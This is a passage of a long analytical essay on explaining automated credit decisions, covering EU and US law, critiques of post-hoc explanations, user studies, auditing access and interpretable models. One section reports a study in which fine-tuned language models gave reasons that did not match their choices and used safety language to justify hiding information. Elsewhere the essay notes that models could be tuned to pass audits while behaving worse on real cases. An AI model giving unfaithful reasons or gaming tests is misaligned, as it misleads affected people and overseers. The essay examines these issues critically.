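Because of this right, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied. The description must be concise and in plain language, so neither an algorithm alone nor a detailed account of every step would qualify. Much of the expert's list would have failed as an explanation on its own, although it would have been a good basis for checking one. A plausible reason that a loan officer makes up afterwards would not qualify either, because the procedure described must be the one "actually applied".

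The Court of Justice suggested that a company could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual, and the $14,000 letter would fit it well. The Court offered this as one suitable method but did not require it. A counterfactual alone might not be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The bank would probably also have to tell the 32-year-old that it used age and income, and explain how they affected the score.

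The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Instead, the authority or court that receives the disputed material must weigh the interests on both sides, and the same applies to other people's protected data. This review also partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that a company could supply a false explanation undetected, because an official with the necessary skill can compare the explanation with the underlying material.

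The ruling came more than five years after the customer's first court victory, and it didn't end her case, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Its interpretation binds other national courts that face the same issue. The right to an explanation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation even though another company refuses the customer. But if a loan officer seriously reconsiders the score along with other evidence, the applicant may not have this right.

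### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (*Right to explanation of individual decision-making*) covers some of those cases, because it applies even when a human takes the final decision. It lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in how the decision was made and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as credit assessment. Systems listed under critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

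The 32-year-old would send the request to the bank, even if another company built the model. As Günther and colleagues point out, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but it is less clear when the right begins to matter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July of that year, kept the general date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. It did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

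But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. A bank can argue that no credit-scoring system legally has that status until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The bank's reading seems stronger, because the article requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed. Unless a court decides otherwise, applicants cannot count on the right in practice before 2 December 2027.

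Many people will have to wait longer, because under the amended transitional rules the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if its particular type and model was first sold before that date. So a bank could install a scoring product in 2028 and owe no explanation under Article 86 if the supplier first sold it in 2027 and hasn't significantly changed the design. Lenders' duties will depend heavily on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

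Applicants may also not know that there is anything to ask about. The Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but that duty is in the postponed sections too. The GDPR may also change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the wider legislative package proposes amendments to it, which were still under negotiation when the AI changes took effect.

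### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses a completed application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough, even if the lender gives the score and the cutoff.

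The duty is light in other respects. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it allows a lender to name a factor without describing how it counted against them. A notice that gives "account balance" as the reason could comply without mentioning $14,000, or even that the balance was too low, though it would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice.

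In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* described the guidance as requiring lenders to send the notices even if another company supplied the model or made the decision. The agency withdrew it in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The withdrawal removed an official interpretation of Regulation B but left the rule itself in place, and the rule makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

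The agency then amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. Its summary, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes on unequal effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for particular groups, but not on the duty to give reasons. Applicants may still be able to do less with the reasons they receive. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendment removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. If a bank's notices showed that it relied heavily on account balances, and this led it to refuse far more applicants from one ethnic group, Regulation B would no longer support a complaint based on that difference alone, although state law might. An applicant can still use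 the notice to correct an error or reapply, or as evidence of deliberate discrimination.

Regulators will also see fewer of the reasons. A separate rule requires lenders to report data on their small business lending, but in 2026 the CFPB dropped the reasons for denial from that data, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. A business owner can still learn why a lender refused a loan, but the agency can't use these reports to find out whether the same reason recurs across thousands of refusals.

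## Whether explanations help people understand and contest decisions

Laws that give loan applicants a right to reasons leave it to the bank to write them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes the reasons almost useless to anyone who wants to challenge the bank. They examine post-hoc explanations of single decisions, such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, which a separate method computes after a model too complex for people to interpret has produced its score.

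Their argument has four premises. A bank and an applicant it has refused have opposing interests. Many explanations fit any one decision of a complex model, so the bank can choose the one that suits it. The applicant can't tell which explanation the bank chose, or why. And an examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the model's decisions directly instead.

### Opposed interests

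When a company builds a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it, both want the most helpful explanations they can get. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. They call a refused loan an adversarial one, meaning only that the parties' interests conflict. The bank knows the applicant might use its explanation to show discrimination, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that nobody can contest.

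The interests of the bank and the applicant partly overlap. A bank earns money by lending, so it gains if a refused applicant becomes a safer borrower and comes back. It also risks a penalty for giving false reasons. The allegations that Earnest settled in Massachusetts included inaccurate notices. Bordt and colleagues add that people who deal with each other for years have a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation makes others trust them less later. But most applicants have no such relationship with the bank. These pressures mainly discourage lying, so they have little effect on a bank that picks the most convenient of several true explanations.

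### Many explanations for one decision

A score from hundreds of decision trees depends on all the features together, and there are several reasonable rules for dividing the credit among them. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so even an expert who examined its workings could not find one. The real cause may also be missing from the data. If smoking made a patient ill but the model has only age and blood pressure, age may be given as the reason.

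They ran experiments on standard public datasets, and on one artificial dataset, to see how much the explanations vary.

| What they varied | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | One person's predicted income, from a model with 12 features | SHAP gave age a large share; DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, ranked capital gains highest |
| Choice of counterfactual | German credit records with 20 features | More than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant |
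| Type of model, with counterfactuals | The same credit records | For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a gradient-boosted model also worked for a logistic regression |
| Type of model, with attributions | Diabetes records, on which two models agreed in 94% of cases | The attributions could differ even where the predictions agreed |
| Comparison data | An artificial population with two groups | Comparing a person with everyone instead of with one group moved almost all the credit from one feature to another |

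In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP charts for the two versions were hard to tell apart. A plausible chart therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful.

Some of the disagreement arises only because the methods measure different things. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but their point is that the bank can choose which thing to measure. The datasets are fairly small, and none of the models belonged to a working lender. But real credit models often have more features, which would probably increase the number of possible explanations.

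A regulator could prescribe the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. This would remove much of the bank's choice, but the bank would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can produce different explanations. On the breast cancer data, one type of model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while another with similarly low error had none. The regulator could also require a readable model. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to readable models, but they knew of no research that tested this where interests conflict.

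The search for the refused loan has already produced four true counterfactuals, so a bank that reports only the $14,000 isn't lying.

### What an outsider can check

The applicant sees one letter, and only the bank sees the alternatives and the settings. A code review might reveal deliberate manipulation, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could object to ordinary design choices, because the bank can defend them on grounds of accuracy. Applicants would have to find each other before they could compare letters, but a group of people under 35 might then notice that they had all received the same vague reason.

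A European court or data protection authority can do more since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which came three years after the critique, because it can now examine the disputed material. It could catch an explanation that contradicts the model, like the good score reported to the Austrian customer. But it could not show that the $14,000 counterfactual was correct and the one combining a $9,000 balance with a pay rise was wrong, because both are true.

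Even a basic check of this kind requires the examiner to enter invented applicants and see what the system decides. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the bank's explanations, because nobody can expect the bank to choose explanations that reveal its own discrimination. The examiner can instead choose the data and look for discrimination directly by comparing decisions for different groups.

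Explanations can suggest where to look. If thousands of letters name the applicant's postcode, an examiner would be sensible to start there. But the bank controls which clues appear in the letters, so the examiner should look beyond them too. Direct testing also has limits. Bordt and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet know which legal questions it can settle, or whether examiners would have the staff and money for it.

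A more serious objection is that the examiner and the applicant need different things. Testing the whole model doesn't tell the 32-year-old how much to save. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial contexts these explanations are "either trivial or harmful", which goes further than their argument supports. They give good reasons not to use a bank's explanation as evidence about its fairness, but a true counterfactual might still help an applicant plan.

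### What "$14,000 would have been enough" leaves out

Even a truthful counterfactual can mislead the person who plans around it. Günther and colleagues, who include two of the critics from 2022, examine what the applicant would naturally infer from the letter. The applicant will assume that having more than $14,000 is also fine, and that the advice will still hold two years later, when they have saved the money and are earning more. They may also assume that it applies to people like them, and tell a 31-year-old colleague with similar finances to save about $10,000 too.

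The letter shows only that an applicant aged 32, with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000, would score 0.49, so it supports none of this. Scores from a model with many trees change in jumps, so another split might raise the score to 0.53 at a balance of $16,000, or to 0.51 at age 34.

We can state the three assumptions precisely. As before, x is the applicant, x′ is the counterfactual, f is the model, and the bank lends if the score is below t.

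- More is also fine: f(x′ + λe) < t for every λ ≥ 0, where e stands for one extra dollar in the account.
- The advice survives other changes: there are limits l and u on either side of x′, and f(z) < t for every applicant z between them.
- The advice works for similar people: there are limits on either side of x, and for every z between them, f(z) ≥ t but f(z + (x′ − x)) < t.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither set of limits carries no information about how the model treats anyone else, if the model could be any continuous function. For any finite group of other applicants and any scores assigned to them, some continuous function produces those scores and also accepts x′, so learning that the model accepts x′ doesn't rule out any scores for the others. A guarantee about larger balances alone doesn't help, because it covers a single line through the space of possible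 applicants, and the chance that a randomly drawn applicant lies on that line is zero. Limits on every feature do help, because the model must then accept everyone inside them.

The proposed remedy is an explanation card, on which the bank states these limits in plain language. The worked example uses German credit data and a single decision tree. On the card, the bank advises an applicant with no savings to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. According to the card, the same advice applies to people under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 marks.

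The condition about the checking account is valuable because few applicants would guess it, and someone trying to look like a better customer might well open one. On another card, about predicted income, the advice for a person with a bachelor's degree is to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The result is guaranteed only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's, so they can't assume that more education would also work.

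With a single tree, the bank can read the limits off the splits that lead to a decision. A forest of 250 trees has no single path to read, and Günther and colleagues used one in this part of their work mainly to illustrate how irregular a model can be. The limits may also be so narrow that the advice is useless, though the card would at least show this. Each combination of explanation method and use needs its own card. Günther and colleagues also designed a SHAP card for doctors and found it harder to keep simple.

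Günther and colleagues leave tests with users to future work. The design of *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an interview study, would suit such tests. Its researchers showed participants explanations of a decision about one applicant, then checked whether they realised that the explanations might not apply to another applicant.

The bank would still choose which counterfactual to put on the card, so the conflict of interests would remain. But the card gives the applicant a claim that can be shown to be false. If the bank promises on the card to lend at any balance above $14,000 and then refuses the applicant at $16,000, the applicant has written evidence of a broken promise. The bank could answer that it has since retrained the model, because the card describes only the model that made the original decision. Applicants would be much safer if the bank also agreed to honour the card for a fixed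 period.

### What user studies have found

Controlled studies have had mixed results on whether people understand explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single figure, counterfactuals with a range, and no explanation. Earlier studies had found that single-figure counterfactuals improved users' understanding and trust, but this study did not confirm that. The researchers are more hopeful about ranges, which resemble the limits on an explanation card, but call for further studies in real applications.

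Studies often ask people how well they understand a system instead of testing their understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with or without text written by a language model, and rated both their understanding and their trust higher with the text. Such ratings do not show that anyone understood the system better. If a bank can raise trust by adding fluent text, it can do so even when the text is inaccurate.

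Explanations can also draw attention away from the decision. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that recommended shift plans to healthcare professionals. They welcomed the explanations, and those who found it easier to explain the system to themselves also tended to trust it more. But the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the recommendations or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan, and the researchers suspect that they read the explanation instead of checking the plan.

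*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In its experiment, 48 people recruited online made parole decisions with help from an AI system, and explanations that pointed out bias made their decisions fairer. But the researchers simulated these explanations with a random number generator. The experiment therefore suggests that people respond to warnings about bias, but it doesn't show whether a real system could supply accurate ones. The participants also acted as decision-makers rather than as people affected by the decisions.

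*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) also reports mixed results in earlier research. Some explanations improved understanding, while others led people to rely on AI too much or too little. One possible reason it cites is that people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against what they expect to gain. If so, someone who needs a loan might read more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. None of these five studies followed refused applicants to see whether an explanation helped them get a decision reversed.

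### Whether language models give their real reasons

Researchers call a language model's stated reason faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence on faithfulness, although its main subject is how training affects the reasons models give.

Researchers further trained three small, openly available models on examples of everyday social norms. One version of each model learned from people's advice about fairness and cheating, and another learned from the same situations with the advice rewritten to favour breaking the norm. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, a personal assistant finds out that its user is hiding debts or an addiction from a partner, and must choose whether to tell the partner.

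Nguyen and colleagues report a systematic mismatch in all three models between the action chosen and the reason given. The models trained to break norms usually gave self-interested reasons, but also used safety language, such as "setting boundaries", to justify hiding information. A system prompt, a standing instruction from the deployer, could bring out or suppress these patterns.

This is weak evidence about lending, because the dilemmas were artificial and a bank would probably use a much more capable model. Comparing stated reasons with choices can show that a reason is unreliable, but it can't show that a reason caused a choice. The finding about prompts may matter most to applicants. If a lender can change the kind of reasons a model gives by rewording an instruction, those reasons may partly reflect what the lender wants people to hear. Bordt and colleagues identified the same problem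 in other methods.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the dispute about faithfulness but argue that a stated reason still counts as an account. In their view, a forum judges the explanation an actor offers because the forum cannot observe the actor's internal process. This works reasonably well if the bank adopts the model's sentence as its own and answers for it. The forum still needs a way to find out whether the sentence is true. It could change only the applicant's age and rerun the application several times, since a language model's answers can vary. If the decision reliably changed while the stated reason remained "savings too low", the reason would have left out the effect of age.

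### Evidence and success in legal cases

Refused applicants can seldom run such a test. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined whether access to evidence was correlated with success in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. The cases came from 19 countries and concerned jobs, credit, housing, healthcare, public benefits, criminal justice and online platforms. A case counted as a success if it produced a judgment for the person affected, a court order, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

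In the 120 cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%) when they had at least partial access to evidence and in 1 of 11 (9%) when they had none. Stewart also graded the organisations' explanations, in a breakdown covering 121 cases.

| Quality of explanation | Successes with access to evidence | Successes without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 (92%) | 1 of 5 |
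| None | 33 of 35 (94%) | 0 of 4 |

The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law could compare results across applicants to the tutoring company iTutorGroup, and showed that the company's software filtered out people over 55. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could not verify the risk score that a Wisconsin court had considered when sentencing him, or compare himself with similar defendants. He challenged the score, but the state's supreme court upheld its use in 2016.

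Selection probably explains much of the gap between 93% and 9%. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. Companies may settle once damaging documents emerge, and judges may grant access more readily when a case already looks strong. People with strong cases could therefore be more likely both to get the evidence and to win, even if the evidence didn't cause the win. Stewart accepts this and uses the survey to show where challenges fail, not to prove that access would change the outcome.

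Stewart also coded every case alone. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he judged access the same way in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that others would agree. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if they made only general ones. This rule may have put stronger cases in the group with access. He also describes a case about LinkedIn's salary estimates as a failure despite access, but his list of cases records it as having no access.

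The 9% figure comes from one success in 11 cases, so one more success would have doubled it to 18%. The breakdown by explanation quality lists 13 finished cases without access, not 11, which would make the rate 8%. Another 17 cases without access were still in progress, so the final rate could be quite different. Each entry in the right-hand column of the table is based on only four or five cases.

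The larger comparison, among people with access, shows no benefit from a better explanation. But more than nine in ten of them succeeded, which left little room for improvement. Some people had access and still lost because the law gave them no claim. All six cases against online platforms failed for this reason under Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

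### A right to query the system

Stewart proposes letting people gather evidence before they go to court. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see each one's score, how certain that score is and how it ranks against other applicants. They would not see the model's internals or its training data. The organisation would have to run the queries on the version of the model that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant.

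Unlike with a counterfactual explanation, the applicant chooses what to change. Even if the bank held age fixed in its own search, the 32-year-old could enter an age of 36 and see the score fall to 0.49. In Stewart's scheme, applicants can appeal if a change reverses the decision or shifts their ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The bank would then have to justify its use of age, though the applicant would not automatically win.

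Banks would object that applicants could use the queries to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to map a model with dozens of features. But an applicant could find the balance they need, to within $1,000 in a range of $0 to $64,000, in six queries by halving the range each time, provided that a larger balance never hurts the application. A counterfactual letter already discloses that figure, so the extra risk seems small.

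Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one. Stewart compares this to fraud in vehicle emissions tests and suggests unannounced inspections by regulators, with penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones.

Applicants may also not know what to test, which is a harder problem. American civil rights groups have long sent pairs of testers to landlords to detect housing discrimination, but those testers are trained. Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 queries that would run automatically, with a report in plain language and publicly funded help for complex cases. The survey can't show how well this would work, because the people who would benefit most rarely get as far as a legal case.

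### Respect and public justification

People may be owed an explanation even if it doesn't help them contest a decision successfully. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's view that a right to explanation rests on informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests with an understanding of how others make decisions about them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk describes a related argument that people who depend on an opaque bureaucracy can suffer setbacks they could neither foresee nor reverse, and that a counterfactual explanation helps them plan by giving them back some control over their future.

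On either view, a bank that gives reasons treats the applicant as someone who can plan and argue. This case for explanation survives the critique by Bordt and colleagues, but the critique makes the duty to explain more demanding. If the bank chose a reason because nobody could contest it, giving that reason would show the applicant little respect.

Pamuk, a political theorist, writes about governments and is less impressed by counterfactuals. She accepts that a correct one gives people more power to get what they want, but argues that it also gives the state more power over them. In her example, a child protection agency uses an algorithm to tell parents what would let them keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. They can't ask the algorithm why this would help, as they could ask a caseworker, and they can hardly refuse. If they comply, they reinforce the pattern the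 algorithm found, which makes the system harder to reform.

Pamuk thinks publishing technical details would not solve this problem, because it mostly empowers experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county released much of its data, described its methods and invited outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased against Black or poor families, and no public process resolved the dispute.

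Pamuk instead wants officials to justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand. They would have to defend its purpose, the target it optimises and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Her main example is the algorithm that assigned grades for A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, after they were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual explanation would have amounted to advice to work harder. The government's account of its aims, which included limiting grade inflation, let people trace the unfair results to officials' choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials lost their posts.

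The grading example supports Pamuk's argument less firmly than she suggests. Students could see their own grades and compare them with their teachers' predictions, so they might have been angry even if officials had given no justification. The algorithm also used no machine learning, as she notes, which made its rules easier to explain. She concedes that her approach needs an engaged public and officials who can be punished.

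A private bank has customers and regulators instead of voters, so a regulator would probably have to demand the justification. The bank would have to defend its use of age, its limit of 0.5 and the effect of both on different groups of applicants. The 32-year-old would still need a separate answer about the refusal.

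## Interpretability tools for technical auditors

When a regulator asks a bank to justify its use of age, somebody has to find out what the bank's model does with age. An auditor could start by running the model on many applications. Examining its internals as well can reveal a bad basis for decisions that happens to give good results on those applications.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that read X-ray images partly by looking for the word "portable". The word described the X-ray machine, but it could still have improved the results, for instance if staff used portable machines for patients too ill to move. An auditor who discovered this could predict problems at a hospital with different equipment before anyone had tested the network there. The auditor could also tell the engineers what to fix, perhaps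 just by cropping the images.

The bank's auditor similarly wants to find out whether the model relies on something forbidden or on an accidental pattern in the training data, how it will treat applicants unlike any in the tests, and which feature or records are responsible when it goes wrong.

### Levels of access

How much the auditor can find out depends on what access the bank gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Three terms help explain these levels. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, its activations are the intermediate results it computes for one input, and its gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

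| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Run test cases, vary one feature at a time, search for inputs that cause failures |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal information, such as probabilities or a few activations | Use that information to guide the search |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Search for failures with gradients, study the internal calculations, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
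| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, records of design choices, internal test results, help from engineers | Check the data and methods, aim tests at likely weaknesses, trace a fault to the decision that caused it |

The auditor who resubmitted the refused application with $6,000 in the account needed only black-box access. Queries like that can prove that a failure exists but can't rule out others, because no auditor can try every possible applicant. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

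An auditor may have access to the model but not to the documents about it, or the reverse. An auditor who had every number in the bank's 250 trees still wouldn't know which years' loans the trees were trained on. If the documents showed that the bank had lent to hardly anyone under 25, the auditor would know to examine that group first.

Companies worry that white-box access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. This arrangement needs careful design because a clever auditor could reconstruct the model from some results. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, since a finding of no problems is weaker evidence when the auditors could only send queries.

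### Models that are readable by design

Rudin would rather the bank used a model the auditor could read. Her main argument is against explaining the bank's model with a second, simpler one that approximates it. If the two models agreed on every applicant, the bank could use the simple one and discard the other. If they agree on 90% of applicants, the simple model misrepresents the bank's model for one applicant in ten, and the auditor can't tell which.

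Even a simple model that closely matches the system it approximates can mislead an auditor who is checking whether the system uses a forbidden feature. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the auditor should report a different finding and the developer should fix a different problem, though the score's effects could still be unfair.

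Rudin's best-known evidence is a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. She points out that if clerks mistyped 1% of them, most people's forms would contain at least one error.

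A computer found those rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. This kind of search can be hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but it took under a minute on the Florida data. An auditor can see at once that the first rule depends on sex, and needs no special tool to question whether a court should accept it.

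Credit scores usually need more gradation than three rules provide. A generalised additive model draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = g₁(age) + g₂(income) + g₃(balance)

The auditor can inspect the balance curve and spot a sudden drop at $5,000. The method handles interactions between inputs poorly. If a low balance predicts default only among people under 35, three separate curves cannot express that, so someone has to add a term that combines balance and age. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive on tables of data, especially small ones, but less accurate where complicated interactions dominate. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a modern version from Microsoft Research, as about as accurate as leading black-box models.

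Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit records do. Later comparisons mostly support a weaker claim. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate. It also reports a study of public policy applications that found no direct trade-off, but also that readable models were not inherently easier to explain. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines were among the best methods, and the ranking of methods was fairly predictable from the characteristics of the data. The ranking was less predictable for classification, which includes predicting whether a borrower will repay.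 Models designed to be very short took significantly longer to train.

A bank has to build a readable model to find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using one. This makes Rudin's weaker policy proposal attractive. Anyone who introduces a black-box model would have to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. Her stronger proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A company that sells scores has little reason to welcome either proposal, because customers may not pay for a model made of three rules they can copy.

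### Feature attribution

If the bank keeps its 250 trees, the auditor will probably turn to feature attribution. SHAP uses a formula from game theory that divides a joint result fairly among the players who produced it, known as the Shapley value. Here the players are features. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i becomes known too. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

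Suppose another lender, with riskier customers, scores them on income and balance alone. Its average score is 0.60. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.55 if only income is known, 0.40 if only balance is known, and 0.30 if both are. The two features can be revealed in two orders.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 | 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25 |
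| Balance first | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.075 | −0.225 |

Income lowered this applicant's risk score by 0.075 and balance lowered it by 0.225, which together account for the whole 0.30 difference between the applicant's score and the average. With 87 features, there are more than 10²⁶ sets of features to consider, so programs estimate these contributions from a sample or use shortcuts that work for tree-based models.

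#### Why the methods disagree

The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, traces many disagreements to the choice of definition. One option is to fill in the unknown values from other applicants chosen at random. The other is to use only applicants who resemble this one in the known features. The two options give the same answer if the features are independent, but income and balance rarely are.

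Suppose the second lender's model doesn't use income. Its average score is still 0.60, and this applicant's balance alone brings the score to 0.30. With random filling, learning the applicant's income doesn't change the expected score, so income gets 0 and balance gets −0.30. With filling from similar applicants, a high income suggests a high balance, and the expected score might fall to 0.50 once the income is known. Income then gets −0.05 and balance −0.25, even though the model doesn't use income.

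The comparison point, or baseline, also matters. An auditor who compares the 32-year-old with the average applicant may find that the $4,000 balance counted heavily, but the balance contributes nothing in a comparison with a borrower who also had $4,000. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise warns that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the baseline changes.

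Another method, LIME, fits a simple model to the scores of invented applicants close to the real one, so its explanation depends on how closeness is defined. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading methods often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way of resolving these disagreements. Sarpong and Commey report that the median correlation in that study between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

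*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports that data scientists tend to favour interpretability methods that seem more consistent, more recent or better grounded in theory, or that match their own intuition. Relying on intuition is dangerous in an audit, whose purpose is partly to find what nobody expected. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites research in which data scientists misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much.

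#### What an auditor can still conclude

Methods that disagree can still be useful, because each may correctly measure something different. When missing features are filled in at random and the scores are calculated exactly, a feature that the model ignores always gets a score of zero. A nonzero score for age therefore shows that the model uses age, but a score of zero doesn't rule this out, since effects can cancel out or the applicant's age may match the comparison point.

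Filling in values from similar applicants can assign a contribution to sex even when the model never receives sex as an input, because other features carry information about it. This is a useful warning about proxies, but the auditor must not report it as proof that the model uses sex.

An auditor should choose the method and the comparison point before seeing any results, and state both in the report. The auditor should then change the suspect feature and run the model again. The US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, as O'Shaughnessy describes it, similarly advises banks to use several statistical tests, because a single test is rarely sufficient.

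Filling in values at random can create unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's scores for them may mean little. A dishonest developer could also make a model behave well on these artificial cases and badly on real ones.

### How much of a model a regulator needs to understand

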